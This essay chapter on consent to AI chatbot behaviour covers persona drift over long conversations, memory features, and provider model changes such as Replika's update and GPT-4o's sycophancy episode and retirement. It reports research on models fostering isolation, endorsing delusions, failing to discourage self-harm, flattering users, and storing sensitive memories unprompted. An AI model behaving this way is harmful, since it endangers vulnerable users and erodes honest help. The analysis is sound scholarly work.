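How much a model's behaviour shifts depends on the subject of a conversation as well as its length. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of three open-weight models in their usual assistant role and in other roles, from consultant to ghost, and used the difference to measure how far a model had moved from its default persona. They then had more advanced models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each kind of subject. The models stayed close to the default in coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about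 AI.

A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position. Requests for checklists or edits kept it near the default, while emotional disclosures moved it away. This evidence suggests that working on Ruth's cover letter would shift the model little, but that the turn to her father's illness might shift it more.

Lu and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between how far a model had moved from its default and how often it then complied with a harmful request, though moving away from the default isn't harmful in itself. In one case study, Qwen 3 32B promised an increasingly isolated user that it would be with them forever, and didn't encourage them to talk to anyone else. The users were simulated, and none of the three models was a frontier model.

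*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbot use. The researchers gave newer models parts of these transcripts and judged the next reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, which rose to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the context. With longer histories, the models also gave more replies that were romantic or otherwise personal, and more that endorsed delusions. Because the researchers picked conversations that had gone badly, these figures can't show how often an ordinary user would get such replies, but they suggest that a short safety test can miss a problem.

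*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found drift in coding sessions too, although Lu and colleagues' findings might suggest that coding is the safest case. The researchers collected 57 long sessions from volunteers, most of them software work. They copied the context at various points and added an unrelated question, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. A model that normally disclaims preferences might instead pick Python and explain why. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant, and the researchers compared these scores with the scores for answers given after meaningless filler of the same length.

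In one session of more than 9,000 steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after filler. A few hardly drifted, and neither the company nor the type of model predicted which ones. Across the 57 sessions, drift was usually present at the first measurement and didn't build up. Compaction, which replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary to save space, didn't reliably remove drift. Over 169 compactions, the average change in drift was only 0.03 points.

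The absolute size of this drift is uncertain. When five judge models scored the same target across the sessions, their scores differed on whether it had drifted at all. The scores were much more consistent about which models drifted more, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than any single score.

Newer models aren't always steadier. In tests from September 2026, Ding and colleagues measured the gap at 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play students with ADHD over 28 turns. Repeating the full instructions reduced drift by 35 to 38%, and corrections written for the particular lapse reduced it by 87%, but nothing they tried eliminated it. These percentages may not apply to Ruth's assistant, because playing a student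 is a different task.

### Consent when neither side knows

In January the provider can't know how Ruth's Sunday conversation will go, because that depends on what she types. Bromwich and Millum hold that only withholding a risk invalidates consent. On their view, if Ruth doesn't know how the conversation will go either, the provider hasn't wronged her by failing to describe it.

But the provider may know a good deal about conversations in general. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. Its example was a chatbot that correctly mentions a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

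A provider can also learn what patterns its own model tends to settle into during a conversation. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation settled into a pattern typical of that model, whatever the topic. Conversations with different partners developed differently, so a conversation with Ruth would be only partly predictable.

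This combination is common in medicine. Mrs Montgomery's doctor couldn't know how the delivery would go, but still had a duty to mention the risk. A patient can give valid consent to a drug without knowing which side effects she will get, or whether the drug has rare ones that nobody has discovered.

By analogy, the provider should tell Ruth that the chatbot's behaviour tends to change in long conversations, roughly how much, and when the change is likely to be greatest. Disclosure is more useful to her than to many patients because she can clear most of the context by starting a new conversation, whereas a patient can't take back a pill she has swallowed. Stored memories may still carry over into the new conversation, though, and lead the chatbot to flatter her.

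The analogy is weaker for stating the risk. A drug label can give the percentage of trial patients who had nausea, but drift has no comparable single figure because it varies with the model, the subject and how researchers measure it. Ruth would learn nothing useful from being told that "behaviour may change by 5%". She could make more sense of a result about something she cares about, such as how often the chatbot still corrected a false claim after 100 messages.

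Ruth may also fail to notice what is happening. In a second experiment, Şenol had older and smaller models track things like budgets and warehouse stock. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, while the coherence of the replies fell far less. Some drugs also cause harm that a patient can't feel, but doctors can order blood tests to look for it. Research that Geng and colleagues cite suggests that people trust language models more with repeated use, so Ruth may check the replies less when she should be checking them more.

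The main weakness of the analogy is that the provider is still involved at message 80. A drug's manufacturer can't adjust a pill once the patient has swallowed it, but the provider's system processes every message and can respond to what is happening. Lu and colleagues kept the model's internal activity within its usual range, which cut harmful responses to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on the ability tests they ran. The provider's ignorance in January therefore doesn't excuse doing nothing in June, when its system is processing the conversation.

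Drift is hard to detect as it happens, and none of the measures Şenol tried gave a reliable early warning across models. However, a provider can easily count messages. OpenAI already shows users reminders to take a break during long sessions, and a provider could add to such a reminder that replies may have become less reliable and that a new conversation would help. Ruth would then learn about the risk when it applied to her, as well as from the terms she accepted months earlier.

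### Whether most drift is harmless

Providers might reply that most drift is too small to need any of this, and some evidence supports them. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off instead of growing without limit, and that restating the model's goal reduced it. GPT-6 barely drifted in Ding and colleagues' tests, and work like Ruth's cover letter seems to cause little drift.

Users also want some drift. If Ruth asks for blunter criticism at message 5, she presumably still wants it at message 50. Changing with the context can also protect people. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that training the chatbot to notice warning signs that build up gradually improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm.

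This reply seems right about most conversations. Changes in tone, or in how much the chatbot explains, mostly don't need Ruth's permission, and a brief description of the tendency would bring many other changes within the agreed range. Asking her to renew her consent every twenty messages would be a mistake.

But a small average change can hide large changes for a few people, and the evidence suggests that those people are often the most vulnerable. What the user asked for also matters. Someone who presses a chatbot to stop hedging is asking for franker answers, not for a chatbot that is less likely to direct her to help an hour later, and she probably doesn't know that her request can contribute to that change.

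Disclosure helps least when a user is in distress. A warning that safeguards may weaken in long conversations is useful to someone calm enough to act on it, but the safeguards exist largely for people who aren't. If a user accepted the warning months earlier, when she was well, that is a poor reason to let the safeguards fail her now. The range of behaviour she agrees to should therefore exclude some changes however long the conversation gets, such as no longer directing a suicidal person to help. If a provider can't keep a model within that limit, it can hand the conversation to a model that does better, as OpenAI says it has done with some sensitive conversations.

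## Memory and personalisation

Ruth can undo most of a long conversation's effects by starting a new one, but memory carries some of what she said into the new one without changing the model's weights. She mentioned her father's illness in March, and in June the model reads a note about it before answering her question about jobs.

### How a remark becomes a memory

Memory usually works in four steps. The system extracts information from a conversation, such as "the user's father is ill". It stores this as a separate entry or works it into a summary of what it knows about the user. When the user writes again, it retrieves whatever looks relevant and inserts that into the context. OpenAI compares the result to custom instructions, the standing directions a user can write for ChatGPT.

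The retrieval step exists because a provider may hold far more about someone than a model can read. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that Gemini 3 can read a million tokens at once, but a user's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google's system therefore searches for relevant items and condenses them to fit, which Google calls "context packing". Even if Ruth knew everything a provider had stored about her, she couldn't tell which parts the model had read before a particular reply.

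### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember

ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, saved a list of entries during conversations. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in April 2025 that draws on many past chats, and later built the whole system around an improved version of it. Since that change, on 4 June 2026, ChatGPT has kept revising a broad summary, so a note that someone is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went.

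The new design keeps memories current but gives users less to inspect. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details, including any "unsuitable for the summary", and that the sources listed under a reply may not show everything that shaped it. Users can correct the summary, turn memory off, or open a temporary chat that creates no memories. Selecting "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to raise a subject but leaves the original information in place. One user complained in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, that the change had disrupted a list they relied on to configure ChatGPT. Some users can switch back to the old list.

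Claude saves memories as separate topics during a chat. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that memory is on by default for individual plans, and that users can read, edit or delete every topic. When Claude draws on an earlier chat, it includes a link to that chat.

By default, Claude doesn't save information about sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. The first time it declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice that lets the user turn these topics on. If the user does, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which a user might want Claude to remember when suggesting recipes. Claude never saves certain facts, such as immigration status or criminal history, even if the user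 asks.

In August 2025, Google added a setting that lets Gemini learn from past chats, and Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* said it would be on by default. By contrast, Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* said that Gemini would use Gmail, Photos and other apps only if the user chose to connect them. The controls can still be confusing. When Google first offered this feature, a user could turn personalisation off for a single chat, but Google noted that Gemini could still use that chat to personalise others.

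### What ChatGPT has stored about people

For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 80 people used their legal right to a copy of their ChatGPT data and gave it to researchers. The files recorded each time ChatGPT saved a memory, so the researchers could trace 2,050 memories, from 65 of the users, to the messages that triggered them. They found a request such as "remember" or "note that" in only 4% of those messages. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* therefore concludes that ChatGPT created the other 96% of the memories unprompted.

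A search for request words can miss requests. The researchers' examples are all in English, although 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got almost the same result when they also searched for requests in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings. They examined 7,051 memories from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found no request for 95% of them. It seems safe to conclude that ChatGPT's older system created most memories without a request.

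The first group of researchers used GPT-4o to classify the memories' contents. GPT-4o found personal data, as EU law defines it, in 28% of them. That figure is probably an underestimate, because the law counts any information that relates to an identifiable person, and a memory attached to someone's account nearly always does. GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the memories, mostly about what people wanted. One memory recorded "a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions".

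About 7% of the 2,050 memories, or around 143, contained especially sensitive data, such as facts about health. OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT wouldn't save such data unless the user asked. But the researchers found only 84 requests to save anything, so even if every request had been about something sensitive, ChatGPT would have saved around 60 sensitive memories unprompted. That estimate is rough, since GPT-4o's labels for personal data matched the researchers' own only 74% of the time.

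Most of the memories were accurate. The researchers report that 84% were grounded in what users had said, but this figure measures shared wording, including wording shared with ChatGPT's own earlier memories. The figure was 63% when the researchers compared memories only with the user's messages in the same conversation. When GPT-4o judged the meaning instead, it rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased from the user's history and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings were too low because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded.

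Zaman and Hoque focused mainly on health. Using a model to classify 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people, they found personal health information in about 21%. They argue that memory turns passing symptoms into lasting traits. If someone asks about a cough, for example, the system may record that they experience "a persistent dry cough" without recording when it ended.

Zaman and Hoque's figures don't support their further claim that memory disproportionately keeps the riskiest disclosures. High-risk material made up about 3.6% of both conversations and memories. Symptoms accounted for 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memories. Their model also labelled 41% of memories as health disclosures, but it gave 82% of all memories the lowest risk score, which was meant for entries with no personal health data. By that score, only about 18% of memories involved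 health.

Both audits studied the older list of saved entries, so their percentages may not hold for ChatGPT's new summary. Zaman and Hoque believe that ChatGPT's data export no longer includes users' memories, which would make the audits difficult to repeat.

### From "bands like Nirvana" to career advice

In the first audit, one person wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." The guess is reasonable, but people also ask for music on someone else's behalf. Venkatachary describes a similar mistake, in which Gemini might infer from a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user likes heavy metal, when the tickets were a present for a brother.

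Suppose Ruth asked for the bands because she was making a playlist for her own brother. The chatbot needs no special permission to read and answer her message. If she has knowingly turned memory on, storing her request is probably fine too. As Manson's account of consent suggests, she can permit a type of act without foreseeing each instance, and most people would expect a memory feature to save tastes in music.

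The entry is wrong, but consent can cover honest mistakes. If someone lets a friend choose the music and the friend chooses badly, she can't complain that she never gave permission. So if Ruth asks for a dinner party playlist in April and gets two hours of grunge, she has reason to be annoyed but probably hasn't been wronged.

Now suppose the system combines the Nirvana entry with a remark about her school days and guesses that Ruth is about fifty. In June she asks which jobs to apply for, and the chatbot leaves out any that would require retraining, without mentioning her age. Her consent to "memory" plausibly doesn't cover this, because the system is using a guess about her age, which she never told it, to influence a decision that has nothing to do with music.

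Neither change would always be enough on its own. Inferring that a vegetarian would like a lentil recipe is harmless, and so is using a stored job title to format a CV. A better test is whether Ruth would expect to be asked for the same fact if the provider wanted it for the same purpose. For example, she would expect a careers service to ask her age before using it to rule out jobs.

A human careers adviser would also guess Ruth's age, but Ruth would know that the adviser could see her, and she could challenge advice that seemed to depend on her age. With the AI system, she has no reason to think that asking for music in February will affect which jobs she hears about in June.

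Mistakes in one memory can also spread to others. In the audit, memories shared more wording with a user's history when the researchers counted earlier memories as part of that history, which suggests that old memories may influence new ones. "User likes Nirvana" could become "User prefers 1990s rock", and each entry would then seem to confirm the other. Google has also seen Gemini rely too heavily on a single interest, which it calls "tunnel vision". For example, someone who likes coffee shops might ask for a trip to Australia and get an itinerary full of coffee shops. Venkatachary adds that corrections don't always last, so a user who says they don't usually eat steak may still get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

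An accurate memory can also cause problems. If the chatbot has stored that Ruth fears failure, it may soften its criticism of her cover letters or choose arguments that play on that fear. She might welcome some tact, but she agreed to the memory feature to get better help with applications, and gentle feedback on a bad letter could keep her from getting an interview.

### Which inferences people accept

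People may be more relaxed about this than the examples suggest. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a memory, a fact extracted from what someone said, from an inference, a conclusion they never stated. The researchers built a tool that draws inferences from a person's ChatGPT history and links each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users then rated 215 inferences about themselves.

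Most participants were more curious than upset. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and one participant compared the experience to reading a journal. But 14 of the 18 found at least one inference uncomfortable. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, and averaged 3.2 for those they found intrusive but unsurprising. This suggests that people might mind less if they knew beforehand what a system might infer, although the researchers didn't test that.

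Participants didn't find every accurate inference acceptable. They judged 166 of the inferences accurate, but thought 23 of those weren't useful for the system to know. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Ruth, who wanted help with job applications, might likewise see no need for a system to remember anything about her father.

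Participants also cared who would use the inferences. Their average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used them to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used them, and 2.34 when other companies' tools used them to take actions. So if Ruth accepts an inference for better answers, the provider can conclude little from that about whether she would let it pass the inference on.

One participant felt they had "consented and signed away that violation" in return for help with emails. That may fairly describe their own choice, but it is hard to extend to the whole group, since 15 of the 18 participants were troubled by how the system could have known what it did. People haven't clearly agreed to let a system reach a conclusion if they don't realise it can.

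The study has limits as evidence about consent. Its participants knew more about AI than most people and had volunteered to see what a model could infer about them. They rated inferences from the researchers' tool, which may differ from those ChatGPT makes. A person can also be comfortable with an inference after seeing it without having permitted it.

### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Specific consent must be tied to a particular purpose, and informed consent requires the person to know at least who will use the data and what for.

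Ruth's consent could meet this standard without her approving every memory. If a provider clearly asked to remember her preferences to give more relevant replies, and she agreed, her consent could cover the Nirvana entry, but not its use for advertising. The guess about her age is harder to judge, because a provider could argue that it also makes replies more relevant. But almost any use of her data could fit that description, so "more relevant replies" is probably too vague to count as a specific purpose.

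A setting that starts switched on raises a more basic problem. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists Memory among the features for which the company relies on consent in the EU and the UK. Yet in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, Google told users that the setting would be on by default, and The Decoder reported the same for Europe. Google may ask people to agree elsewhere in the app. If it doesn't, someone who leaves the setting alone hasn't taken the affirmative action that the GDPR requires for consent.

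Under the GDPR, companies can process personal data without consent when a contract with the user makes it necessary, or when they have a legitimate interest that the user's own interests don't override. Google relies on its contract with users when it processes their data to answer their questions. It relies on legitimate interests to customise its services, and gives the example of using past conversations to make answers more relevant. That sounds very much like Memory, for which Google says it relies on consent.

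Ruth can withdraw consent at any time, but if the company's legal basis is legitimate interests, she can only object, and the company can sometimes refuse. For health and other especially sensitive data, a legitimate interest isn't enough, and a company generally needs explicit consent or another specific exception.

A provider can therefore act lawfully without Ruth's permission. If it relies on legitimate interests, it has judged that its reasons for using her data are good enough. It may be right, but it shouldn't claim that she agreed.

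### Whether to ask about every memory

People have good reasons to want personalisation. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone asks what they need to buy for underwater flash photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves them to work out which parts are compatible. If it has stored which camera they own, it names a suitable trigger. Without memory, Ruth would get tired of explaining her work history every time she applied for a job.

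Asking permission for each memory would spoil much of this. The people in the first audit had about 32 memories each, and ChatGPT saved roughly one for every 11 messages in the conversations that produced them. If Ruth had to approve each one, she would soon be clicking yes without reading. Approval would be even harder with ChatGPT's newer system, which keeps rewriting a summary and may have no single item for her to approve.

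But a provider could ask only about especially sensitive memories. If the audit's estimate is right, there were about two of these per person, so asking would not be much of a burden. Claude's default comes close to this, since it leaves sensitive topics out until the user opts in.

Sorting memories by subject wouldn't catch everything, though. "User likes Nirvana" isn't sensitive, and a filter for health or religion would let it through, along with the school memories that help reveal Ruth's age. A provider would also need to limit what the system infers from ordinary memories and what it uses them for. When a stored fact might matter to a new kind of decision, the chatbot could ask the user before using it.

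## Changes made by the provider

Ruth can start a new conversation or delete the note about her father, but if the provider replaces the model, she cannot restore the old one herself.

Ruth may not notice the replacement, because her conversation history stays in place. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, it wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that existing conversations would "automatically continue" on newer models. If she reopened a chat from February, she would see the old replies, but a different model would write the next one. The new model reads the old replies as part of its context, so it may pick up some of the old model's style.

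Providers make smaller changes too. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by rewriting its system prompt. That month it also reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at two settings. It reduced the time at a third setting by mistake and restored it on 4 February.

Some changes depend on both the provider and the user. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models mid-chat when the subject became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). If Ruth turned from her cover letter to her father's illness, her message could trigger the switch, but under a rule OpenAI wrote for all users.

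### Replika and the end of erotic roleplay

Replika is an app in which people talk to an AI companion. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic roleplay. Lange recounts that people who had talked to their companions for months or years then described them as "cold" or "a different person".

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, used the event to study how attached people become to a particular AI identity. They found that the removal led users to feel their companion was no longer the same, and that this feeling predicted signs of loss, including mourning. Luka later reversed its decision, but accusations of censorship continued, according to *Goodreads, bleak spam and bad dating apps* in the newsletter Links I Would Gchat You.

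Users' mourning after Luka's update is good evidence that the change was material, because someone who would grieve over an update might well have confided less, or never subscribed, if she had known it was coming. The mourning doesn't prove that Luka wronged anyone, since people also mourn when a television series is cancelled.

### Four days of flattery

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it encouraged anger and impulsive actions as well as flattering people. OpenAI recognized the problem by Sunday, changed the system prompt late that day, and on Monday began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day.

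The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together these changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It had no specific test for sycophancy before launch. Its general tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

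That response is poor evidence that users accepted the new behaviour. Ruth might enjoy each compliment on her cover letter and still not want an adviser who praises everything. If she had sent the letter on Saturday because the chatbot called it excellent, Monday's rollback wouldn't have helped her.

OpenAI didn't know how sycophantic the model had become, so on Bromwich and Millum's account it didn't withhold that fact. But it knew it was changing the model, and it didn't announce the change because it expected the effect to be subtle. It later called this an error and promised to announce even subtle updates. It has since listed quite small changes in its release notes, such as an attempt in March 2026 to cut phrases like "You'll never believe…", though Ruth would still have to read the notes to learn of them.

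### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

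On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone. But 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Fifteen days also seems short for the "plenty" of notice OpenAI had promised, especially for anyone who had relied on that promise when deciding to stay.

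Developers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface have had longer. OpenAI gave notice on 14 October that it will shut down the last standard text versions of GPT-4o there on 14 January 2027. Under its policy, OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, and a user complained in a thread on its community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

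Supporters of GPT-4o were still campaigning to save it eight months after it was withdrawn, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an October report from a Chinese technology outlet. One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights without its training data or methods. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that when OpenAI set that date in November, fans complained that the model's replacement was inferior.

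Two studies of the #keep4o hashtag on X show what people objected to. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for things like work. One person had named their companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

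Many people also objected to having no say. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. There was no such clear difference between the two groups in the language of grief. Wu studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a model to sort them by content. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship and 29% cited users' rights.

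Neither study shows what most users thought, since people who post under a campaign's hashtag already support it, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. But the studies suggest that OpenAI could have addressed part of the complaint without keeping the model forever, by giving people more warning and a say in when they switched models.

### Lange's argument

Lange thinks these episodes share a problem that better-behaved chatbots wouldn't solve. A companion app invites people to bring to it the expectations they have of friends, such as commitment, trust and making up after a quarrel. He argues that such expectations make sense only in a relationship that meets three conditions:

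- **Independence:** what each party contributes comes from within the interaction, and not from an outsider's specifications.
- **Non-control:** no outsider has the discretion to decide or alter how either party responds.
- **Non-substitutability:** no outsider can replace, remake or discontinue either party while the interaction formally continues.

A friend can be independent even though her upbringing did much to shape her character, because that character is now her own and she can resist pressure. An AI companion can improvise, but only within limits that the provider set and can change. Users may choose its name and personality within the same limits.

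Non-control fails because the provider can specify how the companion responds, change this without resistance, and end the companion altogether. Lange considers the objection that human relationships have outside managers too. Parents can set a nanny's hours and duties, ask her to be gentler at mealtimes, and dismiss her. But they can't change her temperament, so if they dislike it, they have to hire someone else.

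Non-substitutability fails whenever a provider changes the model but keeps the chat, because a different system is then answering in the same conversation. By contrast, a patient whose doctor retires and is replaced knows that they are starting a new relationship.

A provider in this position has what Lange calls *unilateral relationship revision power*. It can change how the AI interacts with someone from outside the interaction, where that person can't hold it to account. Lange illustrates this with Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Christian woos Roxane from beneath her balcony with words that Cyrano feeds him, so she speaks to Christian but is responding to Cyrano's eloquence.

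Lange argues that telling Roxane about the deception wouldn't solve her problem. Roxane still couldn't hold Christian answerable for words that weren't his, and whatever she said to him wouldn't reach Cyrano. Ruth would be in a similar position if she asked her chatbot why it had become colder.

Lange thinks it is wrong for a provider to combine this power with a design that cultivates the expectations of a personal relationship, though having the power isn't wrong in itself. He gives two reasons. The first is that someone who deliberately leads others to rely on them takes on obligations about that reliance. For example, a financial adviser who has spent months winning a client's trust can't escape these obligations by saying that she never formally promised anything. If her firm scripted the approach, it has obligations too.

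His second reason is meant to hold even if the firm pays compensation and gives proper notice. The firm has still created a setting that gives clients good reason to expect personal continuity, while keeping the power to reassign the adviser at any time. Lange considers it a distinct wrong to build an environment that encourages expectations it can't sustain. The wrong is *pro tanto*, meaning it counts against the design but other considerations can outweigh it.

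He describes three effects on users. When the companion responds to a user's distress with concern, nobody in the conversation has taken on the commitment that concern would normally involve ("normative hollowing"). When she confides in it, she can't confront the company that controls what happens to the information she shares ("displaced vulnerability"). And if an update hurts her, nobody in the conversation can acknowledge the harm and earn back her trust ("structural irreconcilability").

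Lange argues that terms of service don't remove the wrong, because they inform the user as a customer, while her expectations come from how the product treats her in conversation. The adviser couldn't cancel her own obligations with a line in the contract either.

Lange's design principles are meant to impose from outside some of the constraints a friend would be under. Under these principles, a provider shouldn't let a companion say "I'll always be here for you" unless it is willing to keep that promise. It should keep its commercial interests out of decisions about how companions behave, with independent review of updates that affect established users, mandatory notice, and limits on making money from intimate disclosures. If it can't guarantee continuity, it should either stop implying that it can or offer help with moving, a portable copy of the history, and advance warning of personality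 changes with a period in which users can opt out. Lange says these measures would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

### People who use a chatbot as a tool

Lange excludes ordinary tools from his argument, because someone whose office software fails is disappointed but not wronged. But he extends a weaker version to general-purpose chatbots. A provider takes on some of the same obligations if it can foresee that people will use its chatbot as a companion and neither discourages this nor designs for it. This version might cover Ruth once she has spent several evenings talking about her father.

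The exclusion of tools seems hasty, though. One person in Lai's study used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow". That complaint is about reliance rather than friendship, and reliance is Lange's own first reason. A company that encourages people to build their work around a product has led them to rely on it. They can reasonably expect enough time to adjust to changes, even though they can't expect the product to stay the same forever.

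The obligation to deal fairly with users' reliance applies to nearly every regular user, but his complaint about false companionship applies only to those whom the product has encouraged, or knowingly allowed, to treat it as someone.

An unannounced change also creates a practical problem for Ruth the tool user. If the chatbot called her letter weak in April and strong in May, she would want to know whether the letter had improved or OpenAI had changed the model.

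### Whether users should expect updates

Most people know that software changes. A user who has seen several updates is unlikely to be surprised by another, and perhaps she accepted the risk of further changes when she kept using the software.

Lange replies that the design creates the expectations, whatever the user believes about the technology. This is partly right, because people can have grounds to complain about something they predicted. Someone may predict that her brother will forget her birthday and still have reason to be hurt. Similarly, a user can know that updates happen without accepting every update, and she still knows very little about the next one.

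But Lange seems to underrate disclosure inside the conversation. Suppose a companion never claimed that it would always be there, told its user two months in advance that the company was replacing the model, and marked where the new one took over in the chat. She would know that something had ended, as a patient does when her doctor retires. Lange's first principle already concedes that a provider can cultivate fewer expectations. Disclosure is one way to do this when it changes how the companion talks, which a clause in the terms does not.

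The Cyrano example is also less decisive than it looks, because once Roxane knows, she can find Cyrano and demand an explanation. GPT-4o's users did something like this in August 2025, and OpenAI restored the model. Lange would say that the company answered them as customers and that even a reversal is another use of the same power, which is a fair point about friendship.

Consent is different because Ruth gives it to the provider, not the chatbot. The provider has to ask her, keep to what she permitted and respond if she complains, but it doesn't have to take part in the conversation. Lange's argument therefore doesn't rule out her consenting to updates within an agreed range, though it does show that such consent doesn't cancel the other expectations the product has given her.

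### Removing a harmful trait

A provider does not need permission for every change of personality. OpenAI, for example, did not need to ask users before undoing the April update. Ruth's consent gives her no right to make the provider keep flattering her. Similarly, a doctor may stop prescribing a sedative that is harming a patient, even if the patient wants more.

But the doctor shouldn't stop it overnight if the patient has taken it for years. The sycophantic update lasted four days, so hardly anyone had come to depend on it, but GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days, on and off. According to Lange, a good enough reason can make the change permissible overall, but the provider still owes people notice and help with the transition. In an emergency, the provider may have to act first and explain afterwards.

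Some critics consider GPT-4o itself harmful. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, Terre argues that its training made it prone to sycophancy and to reinforcing delusions. Terre takes the campaign to save the model as evidence of this, arguing that the model had shaped people into resisting its retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of GPT models' psychological safety, similarly treats the campaign as grief rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable.

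This argument has some merit. If a product was built to please, a person's attachment to it is weak evidence that it is good for her. But taken too far, the argument makes every objection a symptom, and no user could reasonably complain about losing a model. A demand for more notice makes sense whether or not the user is grieving. And in January 2026 OpenAI cited low usage and better replacements, not harm, which are reasons to stop maintaining a model but hardly reasons to hurry.

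Replika is the hardest of the three cases. Adults had chosen erotic roleplay, and many valued it, so Luka couldn't assume it was harmful. Luka was still free to stop offering the feature, but it owed people a warning, ideally before they had built a relationship around it.

### What the law requires

Contract law generally lets a company change a continuing service, within limits. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term may be unfair if it lets a company alter the contract without a valid reason specified in the contract. Under the Digital Content Directive of 2019, which deals specifically with digital services, a company can make changes beyond those required to keep the service up to standard only if the contract permits them and gives a valid reason. The company must also inform the consumer clearly and can't charge extra for the change.

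If the change makes the service worse for the consumer in more than a minor way, the company must tell her reasonably far in advance, and she can end the contract free of charge within 30 days. She does not have this right to end the contract if the company lets her keep the unmodified version at no extra cost, an option that resembles Lange's opt-out.

US law varies by state and leaves more to the contract. In *Douglas v Talk America* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a telephone company couldn't bind a customer to new terms just by posting them on its website, because customers have no duty to keep checking. But when a company gives notice, courts often treat continued use as acceptance.

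These rules fit prices and features better than personality. The 2019 directive judges a change by what is normal for services of that kind, so a colder tone might count as minor however much it matters to a particular user. A provider would also argue that a more capable model makes the service better. Even where Ruth has the right to end the contract, doing so doesn't get her the old model back. If no other service offers an equivalent, her decision to stay is weak evidence that she accepts the change.

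## Persuasion that changes the person who consented

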